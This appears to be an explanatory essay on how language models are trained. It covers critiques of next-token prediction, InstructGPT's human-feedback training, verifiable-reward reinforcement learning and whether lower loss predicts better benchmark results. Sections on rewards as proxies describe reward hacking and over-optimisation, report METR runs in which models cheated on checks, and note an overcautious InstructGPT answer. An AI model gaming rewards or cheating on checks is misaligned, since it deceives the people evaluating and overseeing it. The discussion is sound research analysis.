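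The calculation shows that children have another very large source of data, but it doesn't show that text is insufficient. Raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since a child staring at a blank wall still receives two megabytes per second. LeCun's own design discards most visual detail as useless, so he can hardly count all of it as data that helps a child learn.

His stronger evidence is how slowly machines learn physical skills. At ECCV, he said that a 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while developers have billions of hours of recorded driving and still have no car that can drive itself everywhere. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) quotes him as saying that understanding language "turns out to be easy" compared with understanding the real world. Driving systems are not language models, so this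 comparison is a test of imitating recorded behaviour in general.

LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that next-word prediction excels at predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, The Korea Times reports. The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that language models are "becoming really good at generating code" and will probably become more useful. In the system he describes, a language model would handle conversation and work directly on code, mathematics and documents, where the reasoning takes place in symbols. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* says that AMI Labs now presents world models as complementary to language models. But LeCun ended the ECCV keynote by telling his listeners to stop working on language models.

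LeCun's concession therefore covers much of what people want from a language model. A defender of token prediction can add that writers have already done much of the abstraction he asks for. "The bottle fell over" leaves out the reflections on the glass because the writer did not care about them. A model that outputs tokens also need not represent the world in tokens. The network trained on Amazon reviews predicted single characters, yet it developed a unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. LeCun's objection is thus much stronger against predicting pixels than against predicting text. It still applies to text when a model needs to learn things people rarely write down, such as how far a bottle can lean before it tips.

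Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LeCun, shares LeCun's doubts about language models and his interest in world models, but expects LeCun's solution, JEPA, to fail. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he calls JEPA "just another opaque, uninterpretable neural network". He thinks a world model needs explicit, structured knowledge about time, space, causes, people and objects, in a form that a program can look up and reason with. In his view, predicting abstract representations instead of tokens changes too little, because neither gives the system facts it can retrieve and check. Marcus, too, has not yet shown that a system built his way would do better on the same problems.

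### What each argument predicts

These disagreements are partly about what words like "meaning" and "goal" should cover, which no experiment can settle. But each argument also has consequences that researchers can check:

- If form cannot teach meaning, networks trained only on text should represent which words resemble each other, but not the situations the words describe. They should also fail on requests unlike anything in their training text, however much they have read.
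- Bender and Koller name a test themselves. Some systems learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any paired sentences. If these matched systems trained on paired translations, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. They leave themselves a way out, however, since one could also conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding.
- Sutton's argument implies that models will be better at predicting what people say than what actions lead to. Reward training on top of a language model should work well in mathematics and much less well where only experience can show whether an action succeeded. In the long run, systems that learn from experience should overtake those that start from human text.
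- On LeCun's view, more text and lower loss should keep improving code and mathematics while leaving large gaps in physical reasoning and planning. Models that predict abstract states should close those gaps with less data. Marcus expects such models to keep many of the failings of language models unless they also contain explicit knowledge.
- LeCun has given dates as well. 김 reports his forecast of October 2025 that today's language models will be obsolete within five years. In the 2026 interview, he said that the need for a new paradigm will be obvious to everyone by early 2027, which is a forecast about opinion among researchers more than about what the models can do.

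## The view that prediction gives ability and later training gives the purpose

Most companies that build chatbots treat pre-training on next-word prediction as the source of a network's abilities. They don't trust prediction alone to produce a useful assistant, so they add a later, much cheaper stage of training to direct those abilities towards what people want.

Later work followed the example of InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its base model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues wrote that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and they therefore called the language-modelling objective "misaligned".

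"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" includes an example in which the prompt is a request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT began to tell the story. GPT-3's response is a reasonable prediction, because writing assignments on the web often appear in lists.

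### The three steps of InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom Ouyang and colleagues call labelers. The labelers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written. In the first step, instruction tuning, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these responses.

In the second step, the labelers ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers. A separate network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give any response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). For each pair in which labelers preferred response w to response l, its training loss is

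$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If one response scores 1 point higher than the other, the reward model's predicted probability that a labeler will prefer it is 73%, rising to 95% for a difference of 3 points.

The third step was reinforcement learning. The model wrote its own responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each response as a whole, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The model had no human text to match at this stage.

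Labelers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions being followed. Many of the test prompts came from people already using early InstructGPT models, which could have favoured InstructGPT, but the results hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3.

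The small model started from a much worse predictor of web text, so a lower loss does not guarantee a more useful model when the later training differs. Other studies have measured whether a lower loss helps when the later training is the same. Ouyang and colleagues also saw loss and usefulness diverge within a single training run. During the first step, the loss on demonstrations the model had not seen got worse after one pass through the data, but they continued for 16 passes because the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving. The loss probably got worse because the model became too confident about exact wording, which is penalized whenever a labeler phrases an answer differently but does little harm to a reader.

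InstructGPT also followed instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, although both were rare in its later training. These skills most likely came from pre-training. When GPT-3, without the later training, was asked what a list in a short program was for, it answered about half the time and otherwise did something else, such as writing out multiple-choice options.

### Rewards for answers that a program can check

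For some tasks, a program can replace the labeler. It can compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run the model's code against unit tests, and return a reward of 1 or 0. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, made the method widely known.

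A widely used algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of G answers to the same problem. It then gives answer i, whose reward is r_i, the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s its standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, describe such methods as guess-and-check: the model still trains on next tokens, but they are the tokens of its own answers, weighted by reward.

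If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every weight is zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems. This suggests that rewards may only be able to strengthen what a model already does occasionally.

### Whether rewards add ability or reliability

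Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the average share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@256 is the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts. If reward training adds ability, it should raise both.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model from Alibaba, with GRPO on olympiad-level problems and tested it on others from the same collection:

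| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model is nearly three times as likely to be right on the first attempt, but the base model solves more problems when both get 256 attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues found the same reversal in other model families, and in code and visual problems as well as mathematics.

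A small calculation shows how both changes can happen together. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training on other problems makes the successful approach rarer, so that it works in only 0.1% of attempts, that chance falls to 23%. Pass@1 on this problem drops by only 1.9 percentage points, which gains on other problems easily outweigh.

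Results on individual problems fit this account. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a reward-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues also had both models answer two of these problems and found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. They concluded that current reward training makes correct reasoning more frequent but does not create new kinds of reasoning.

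However, pass@256 can overstate a model's reasoning ability, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read solutions to the hardest problems themselves, and for most of them found at least one valid argument from the base model. But one of the two solutions they print as examples is less sound than they suggest. In a problem about the 900 residents of Aimeville, it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, giving the correct answer of 73. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) explains the curves differently, arguing that rewarding correct answers also encourages correct reasoning. Pass@256 would miss such an improvement because it counts any solution with the right answer, whether or not the reasoning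 is sound.

Other studies have found the same basic pattern. Cai and colleagues tried ordinary reward training on five models and found that average pass@256 fell by 0.5 percentage points. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the curves also crossed for a 14-billion-parameter model and calls this result decisive, although the test had only 30 problems.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide the best evidence against a general version of Yue's conclusion in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They built an artificial task in which they knew everything the model had seen in pre-training. The task's rules replace a short string of letters with a single letter. For example, "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". They first trained a small network to predict chains of these replacements, then rewarded it only when it reduced a long string to the correct final letter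 within 256 tokens.

The researchers made the harder problems too long to solve within the limit by applying one rule at a time. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reward training, the model solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules into single steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". These combined steps were correct, and the model reused them across problems. They became its most common kind of step only after about 12,500 rounds of training.

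The model could learn the shortcuts because 60% of the training problems were short enough for the old method, so some attempts earned a reward and any shortcut in them could spread. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a simpler method that keeps the successful answers and trains the model to predict them. With the simpler method, the model improved faster at first and then stalled. It learned to copy everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm, whereas GRPO also discouraged steps that were common in failures.

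The experiment shows that a reward can produce procedures that the base model almost never uses. But each new step compresses steps the model already knew, and the token limit made this compression necessary. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved some of the same problems using the uncompressed steps. The researchers did get a similar result with Qwen3-4B, a general language model, when it had to simplify logical circuits.

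Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pre-trained small networks on arithmetic word problems that take two to ten operations. On problems of that length, reward training raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 on longer problems rose by as much as 42%. Reward training thus extended what the model could do when the training problems were slightly too hard for the model to solve reliably. Yue and colleagues may have found no such gain because they tested competition mathematics, which is well represented in pre-training text.

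*KARL* (2026) reports gains at every number of attempts for a model acting as an agent on tasks that require finding and using information. The gains included solving questions that the model had not trained on and had never solved before. This is weaker evidence than the letter-rewriting experiment, because the model may already have been able to solve questions that it failed in a limited number of attempts.

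### A task that prediction alone fails to teach

Tsilivis and colleagues explain mathematically why a reward can help so much. In their task, a model reads a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and must give their product. A neural network that sees only lists and answers needs an enormous number of examples to learn this, because changing any single number flips the answer. If the examples also show the running product after each number, the task becomes easy.

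In their training text, a fraction p of the examples show these intermediate products and the rest give only the answer. The network soon learns to do the long calculation correctly, but it also learns how often the text contains one. It therefore writes a long, correct solution with probability p and otherwise guesses, which makes it right with probability

$$p+\frac{1-p}{2}=\frac{1+p}{2}$$

With p at 0.25, that is 62.5%. Accuracy is lower if the model always writes its most probable token. Long solutions begin by repeating the first number in the list, and short answers match that number half the time by chance, so it is the most probable first token. Once the model has written it, the probability of continuing the calculation is 2p/(1+p) and that of stopping is (1−p)/(1+p). Stopping is more likely whenever p is below one third. At p = 0.25, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, so the model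 copies the first number, stops, and is right half the time.

Here the network predicts the text as well as it can, but most of the text leaves out the working. In the experiments, networks trained on lists of 50 numbers, with a quarter of the examples worked out, were still guessing after more than ten million examples. A larger network would not have helped, because learning the short form required too many examples.

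The model then answers new questions and is trained only on its correct answers. This keeps all of the long solutions but only half of the guesses, so the share of long solutions rises from p to 2p/(1+p). Each round doubles the odds of a long solution. From p = 0.25, one round raises the share to 0.4, which is above the threshold, so the model's most probable answer is then always correct. From p = 0.01, crossing the threshold takes six rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified model and observed the same behaviour in transformers, the kind of network that language models use.

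They found something similar in more realistic tasks. Networks learning to multiply five-digit numbers from data in which a quarter of the examples showed the working went from almost no correct answers to nearly all correct once training with rewards began. When the numbers had seven digits and only a tenth of the examples showed the working, the networks did not learn the long method at all in pre-training, and the rewards made no difference.

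This result supports Yue and colleagues on where the ability comes from, since the base model could already use the correct method and a few samples would have shown it. But a user who asks once and gets an answer that is no more reliable than a coin flip would not say that the model can do the task. Prediction training also didn't teach the model that the long answers were the good ones. The proof assumes that the pre-training text contains correct worked examples, which is plausible for school arithmetic but much less so for unsolved problems.

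### Rewards are proxies too

A reward, like the loss, only approximates the goal and can diverge from it. InstructGPT's reward model predicted preferences correctly 72% of the time for the labelers who supplied its training data and 70% for other labelers. The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and they had to guess the intentions of the customers who wrote most of the prompts.

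Training against such a score for long enough leads to over-optimisation: the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. The reward model has learned from ordinary responses, so its errors on unusual ones can be large, and training searches for whatever scores highest, errors included. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for departing from the model π₀ that came out of the first step. The quantity to maximise for a response y is then

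$$r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where π is the model in training and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, each response has its original probability multiplied by e^{r/β} and then rescaled. Suppose that normal responses score 5, and that one response in 10,000 is impressive-sounding nonsense that the reward model mistakenly scores 6. With β at 0.5, nonsense remains below one response in 1,000. With β at 0.1, it makes up 69% of them. A stronger penalty has its own cost, because it also holds back the changes that people want.

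Even an accurate reward model reproduces whatever its labelers were told to prefer. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such answers come partly from their own instruction to reward humility. (Tests that give no credit for admitting uncertainty push models the other way.)

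Using a program to check answers removes the labeler's taste from the reward, but the program usually checks only the final result, so it would give the Aimeville solution full marks. Exploiting such a weakness in the reward is called reward hacking, and *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) notes that both hand-written and learned rewards are vulnerable to it. Zhang and colleagues reduced reward hacking by also checking the intermediate steps. They could do this because they had generated the problems themselves and knew every correct step.

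The same gap now affects measurements of what models can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In its figures from January and May 2026, this 50% time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Pre-training and reward training both changed between those models, so the rise does not show how much each contributed. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's June 2026 estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. A model that has learned to pass checks may do so without completing the task, although METR's range does not establish that reward training caused the cheating.

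### Where the division of labour breaks down

The idea that prediction gives a model ability and later training gives it purpose is only roughly right. It does explain why InstructGPT improved so much with so little computation, and why a base model may rarely use a method it is capable of using.

Reward training can damage abilities. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some reading comprehension tests and at translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of the loss by mixing next-token prediction on pre-training text into the reinforcement learning. This worked better than increasing the penalty for diverging from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

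Prediction can also add ability late in training, given suitable text. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to predict the written-out reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. Cai and colleagues used far less text. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems that a model could barely solve or could not solve at all, trained it on a teacher model's solutions, and then resumed training with rewards. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models. In both cases, the models learned new methods by predicting another model's reasoning, which suggests that the choice of text matters at least as much as the choice between prediction and reward.

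The pre-training text limits what reinforcement learning can achieve later. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the setting of the word problems, for instance from a zoo to a school, while keeping the arithmetic the same. Reinforcement learning failed in the new setting when simple examples in that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training text, but at 1% it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore suggests choosing the last part of the pre-training text to teach the basic skills that reinforcement learning will need, rather than to get the best test scores before reinforcement learning starts.

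Later training also doesn't settle what the purpose should be. InstructGPT's labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and worked largely on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues say that no training process can satisfy everyone's preferences at once. They also had the labelers put helpfulness to the user first during training, and the resulting model usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm.

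Rewards are easiest to supply where a program can recognise success or a labeler can judge it by reading. Sutton's objection that prediction never measures what an answer leads to still applies to many other tasks. A labeler who compares two explanations of how to fix a leaking tap can say which is clearer, but will not see whether either one stops the leak.

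## Whether models with lower loss perform better

Pre-training a large language model is too expensive to repeat for every possible design. Developers usually train small versions, compare their loss on unseen text, and use the design with the lowest loss for the large model. This only makes sense if lower loss leads to better downstream performance, which means better results on the tasks people care about. Researchers mostly measure those results with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers.

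Models with much lower loss have generally performed better, but small differences in loss often do not predict which model will perform better. Some settings that lower the loss also make a model perform worse after further training.

### Models of different sizes on one curve

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for a close link between loss and performance in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They pre-trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using the same tokenizer and network design. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, and tested it on 12 benchmarks. Training ended after 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens.

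The results for the six English benchmarks are below. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so −1 means a checkpoint with a lower loss always scored higher. A Pearson correlation of −1 means the points lie on a straight line.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer factual questions from memory | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation of an event | −0.996 | −0.994 |
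| WinoGrande | Work out what a pronoun refers to | −0.978 | −0.988 |
| RACE | Answer questions about a passage | −0.977 | −0.963 |
| GSM8K | Solve mathematical word problems | −0.975 | −0.874 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | −0.804 | −0.903 |

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the points are successive checkpoints from only three training runs, and nearly everything about a model improves during a run. Any two quantities that improve steadily will have a rank correlation close to −1 or +1, whether or not one depends on the other.

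Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss, although a smaller model has to train on more text to reach a given loss. Du and colleagues checked this by training 28 more models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. These models mostly showed the same relationship between loss and score. So did figures taken from the published graphs for Meta's LLaMA models, except that the largest LLaMA did worse early in its training than smaller ones at the same loss.

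In these experiments, it made no difference whether a model reached its loss by being large or by training on a lot of text, but the corpus, tokenizer and design were the same throughout. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proposes the general principle that models with equal loss have equal capabilities as long as the pre-training data stay the same. It relies mainly on a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and others, which found that the match between loss and capabilities held across changes in size, training settings, network design and even tokenizer. The paper's own small check compared two variants of the standard network, with 4 to 134 million parameters, on a few easy benchmarks, and accuracy followed the same trend for both.

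If the principle is right, developers can use loss to choose between two network designs, but not between two collections of training text. For example, a model trained on textbooks and one trained on forum posts may each have a low loss on their own kind of text, but those losses don't show which model would do better in an exam.

### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gets 25% of them right. The models that Du and colleagues trained stayed at about 25% until their loss fell to roughly 2.2, a perplexity of 9, and then began to improve. Scores on GSM8K, its Chinese translation and C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exams, followed the same pattern at about that loss. On the other eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start. The correlation is weaker for MMLU because checkpoints that score no better than guessing are ranked by chance.

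Researchers had already used the term "emergent abilities" for things that large models can do and small ones can't. Du and colleagues instead call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition better accounts for small models trained for a long time. LLaMA-13B, for example, beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text.

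In 2023, Schaeffer and others objected that apparent jumps in ability can come from the way a test is scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.5, it answers 0.1% of the questions correctly. At 0.8 it answers 11%, and at 0.9 it answers 35%. Steady progress on single tokens would look like an ability that suddenly appears.

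Du and colleagues tested this objection by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with measures that change gradually. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also started to improve only below the threshold. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. It was already falling above the threshold, but it can fall without the model learning any answers. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75.

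This reply works well for multiple-choice exams, but less clearly for GSM8K, where a solution takes many steps and the objection is strongest.

The figure of 2.2 is specific to the text and the tokenizer. If the tokens were 10% longer, the same quality of prediction would give a loss of about 2.4. The difficulty of forecasting is more general. Someone who had only trained models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen flat MMLU scores, with no sign that they would rise at lower loss.

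Benchmark scores often change irregularly as models grow. In a 2025 study, Lourie and others found a close linear fit in only 39% of cases. On some tasks scores jump, and on others they fall, sometimes recovering later.

Loss can still rank models correctly in the other 61%. On GSM8K, for example, a lower loss nearly always went with a higher score, but the curve fails a test for a straight line because it is flat and then rises. The 39% figure concerns how well scores can be predicted in advance. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend using loss to choose between designs, though they accept that it may not show which tasks will improve.

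### The text used to measure the loss

Researchers can compare models from different developers by measuring their loss on the same new text in bits per character, which corrects for their different tokenizers. Huang and colleagues did this for about 30 public models in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They used loss on web pages to predict scores on knowledge benchmarks, loss on computer code for programming benchmarks, and loss on research papers for mathematics benchmarks. In each area, average scores fell almost linearly as loss rose, with a correlation of about −0.95.

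This comparison seems to break the principle that Lourie and colleagues propose, because its models had not trained on the same data. But Huang and colleagues chose text that resembled the tasks, averaged over several benchmarks and compared models of very different strength, all of which make a close correlation more likely.

The choice of text can matter a great deal, as Yandex's Alice AI Team (2026) reports in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*. The team followed the usual practice for choosing a learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and a batch size, the number of tokens used for each update. It trained smaller models with various settings and looked for the lowest loss on documents held back from the training collection.

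The team then tested the result by training two models on 2 trillion tokens, one with the predicted batch size and one with half that size and a recalculated learning rate. The second model did slightly better, which should not have happened if the predicted batch size was close to the best one. Its average score was 64.44%, compared with 63.98% for the first, and of 59 benchmarks, it did significantly better on ten and worse on one. About three would have differed by chance at the significance level the team used.

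To find out what had gone wrong, the team compared the ranking of models by loss with their ranking by average benchmark score:

| Text used to measure the loss | Agreement with the benchmark ranking |
|---|---|
| Held-out training documents | 42% |
| Selected web pages | 87% |
| Benchmark data | 93% |
| Selected code | 94% |

If agreement means the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, 42% is slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The loss is an average over all the training data, much of which has little to do with any benchmark.

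The high figures overstate how well loss tracks performance. The team chose the code samples because loss on them agreed with programming benchmarks, and measuring loss on benchmark data is close to running the benchmark itself. The low figure is more informative because it comes from held-out training documents, which developers normally use to measure loss. Switching to the other texts also raised the recommended learning rate from 0.00051 to 0.00082.

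Loss also depends on whether the model has seen the text before. Du and colleagues plotted the loss on training text, which is close to the loss on new text only if the model rarely sees a passage twice. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the same 75 million tokens up to 100 times. Its loss on new text was lowest after 16 passes, then rose steadily as the model memorised the training text.

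Even on well-chosen new text, loss can mislead when the models come from different families. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested six models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and three from Meta's Llama family on four tasks from customers of their company, Baseten. Within each family, lower loss went with better results on every task. Across both families together, the correlation between loss and results was only −0.35. On some tasks, the Llama models had lower loss than Qwen3 models of similar size but did worse. The families' different tokenizers may account for some of the mismatch, because O'Neill and colleagues measured loss per token.

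### When the differences in loss are small

The range of losses being compared helps explain how Yandex's report could find 42% agreement when Du and colleagues found a correlation of −0.996 for TriviaQA. Du and colleagues compared checkpoints from early in training with finished models, while a developer choosing a learning rate compares models that are nearly equally good.

Suppose that benchmark scores rise by one point for every 0.05 nats the loss falls, and that other differences between the models shift their scores at random, with a standard deviation of one point. Among models spread evenly over a range of 1 nat, the correlation between loss and score would be −0.99. Over a range of 0.02 nats, it would be −0.11. The link between loss and performance is the same in both cases, but in the narrow range the other differences hide it.

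The fine-tuning experiments at Baseten include a case like this. Fine-tuning means training a finished base model further on a smaller set of examples, usually for a particular use. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with many combinations of learning rate and batch size, and had another language model grade the results of 220 runs. The correlation between loss and quality ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, depending on the model and the fine-tuning method. For the model and method with the weakest correlation, on two of the four tasks, the eight runs had very similar losses and the correlation was close to zero.

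The setup of these experiments made a close link between loss and performance likely. The loss was measured on examples of the task itself, and Baseten had produced those examples by revising answers until they passed the same kind of evaluation later used to grade the models. The correlation of −0.88 is therefore weak evidence of how well loss on general web text predicts performance.

Luck in choosing the settings can also outweigh small differences between designs. Lourie and colleagues trained many small models with random settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who compares two designs using only a few settings for each may therefore pick the one that happened to get better settings. Lourie and colleagues needed about 256 settings per size to predict accurately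 how the loss falls as models grow, and with 16 or fewer they found no reliable pattern.

A small drop in loss can still come with a large gain in ability. In experiments with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, the Alice AI Team changed the mechanism that carries information forward from earlier tokens. This lowered the loss by about 0.02 nats and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points. Changing how the network combines the outputs of its layers lowered the loss by 0.017 nats and raised the score on the English GSM8K problems by 4.9 points. At the rate assumed above, either change would have raised scores by less than half a point.

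The same drop in loss can raise test scores by different amounts. Loss is an average over all tokens, so better predictions of the few that matter most, such as the murderer's name in a detective novel, may barely change it.

### Settings that lower the loss and hurt later training

Most users care about how good a base model becomes after post-training. Several researchers have found that the base model with the lowest loss is not always the best one to train further. The clearest examples involve two ordinary training settings.

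Weight decay is a training setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each update. Many developers set it to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models that differed only in this setting, then fine-tuned them on the same tasks, including mathematical and medical reasoning. They did this for five combinations of model and training length.

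The models in one group had a billion parameters and trained on 140 tokens per parameter. The usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest loss, 2.609 (a perplexity of 13.6). A setting of 0.3 gave 2.621, and a setting of 1.0 gave 2.706 (a perplexity of 15.0). After fine-tuning, both models with higher losses did noticeably better than the one with the lowest loss.

Across all the groups, models with a lower loss tended to do better after fine-tuning, though no group had more than ten models. But in four of the five groups, the setting that gave the best results after fine-tuning was higher than the one that gave the lowest loss.

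The other setting is the learning rate at the end of pre-training. Developers normally reduce it as training goes on, because smaller steps let the loss settle at a lower value. *Pre-Training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of reducing the rate with keeping it constant after a short warm-up. The table below shows the results for 8-billion-parameter models, all trained on the same text. "Late drop" means the rate stayed constant for most of training and fell only near the end. Each figure is the difference from the best model with a falling learning rate in that column.

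| How the learning rate fell | Final rate, as a share of the maximum | Loss | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stayed constant | 100% | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Late drop | 10% | +0.019 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Late drop | 0% | +0.014 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Straight line | 10% | +0.013 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| Straight line | 0% | 0.000 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
| Cosine curve | 10% | +0.009 | −2.2 | −0.3 |
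| Cosine curve | 0% | +0.008 | −2.3 | −0.1 |

The scores before fine-tuning are averages over seven benchmarks of question answering and common sense. The scores after fine-tuning are averages over three other benchmarks, which test instruction following, exam knowledge and truthfulness.

The model trained with a constant learning rate had by far the highest loss but the best results after fine-tuning. For the models with a billion parameters, the constant rate raised the loss by 0.071 nats and the final score by 0.3 points. Yet among the six larger models trained with a falling rate, lower loss correlated almost perfectly with a better score after fine-tuning, so a developer who had tried only those six would have had good reason to treat loss as a reliable guide to that score.

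The scores before fine-tuning count against the principle that loss is a sufficient guide when models are trained on the same data. All seven models shared the same training text, tokenizer and design, yet the constant-rate model outscored four of the six others while predicting text much less well. Lourie and colleagues go too far when they write that loss "fully captures capability" under these conditions, though it may do so approximately over a wide range.

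A difference of one or two points between individual runs doesn't prove much on its own. But the constant-rate model's advantage after fine-tuning appeared at both model sizes, and again when Yano and colleagues added a stage of pre-training on higher-quality text. At one size, the model with the lowest loss and the best scores at the end of that stage scored 2.5 points lower than the constant-rate model after fine-tuning.

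### Why equal loss can hide a difference

A network can reach the same loss with many sets of weights, and some may be easier to adapt to other tasks. In 2022, Liu and others found models with identical pre-training loss but different accuracy on later tasks. According to O'Neill and colleagues, Liu's group linked the difference to flatness, which is how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

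A model in a shallower valley of the loss might forget less of what it learned when it is fine-tuned. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance d from the bottom of a valley with curvature h, the loss on the original text rises by about ½hd². For d = 0.2, the loss rises by 0.2 nats in a steep valley with h = 10 and by 0.02 nats in a shallow one with h = 1. Yano and colleagues found that reducing the learning rate left models in steeper valleys.

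O'Neill and colleagues got mixed results when they tested this idea on fine-tuned models. Once they knew the loss, flatness did not help them choose learning rates and batch sizes for the customers' tasks. It did better at predicting which models could still follow general instructions after fine-tuning, though this result comes from only eight models, too few to settle the matter. Across those models, which were trained with two algorithms, flatness had a correlation of 0.71 with that ability, compared with 0.36 for low loss.

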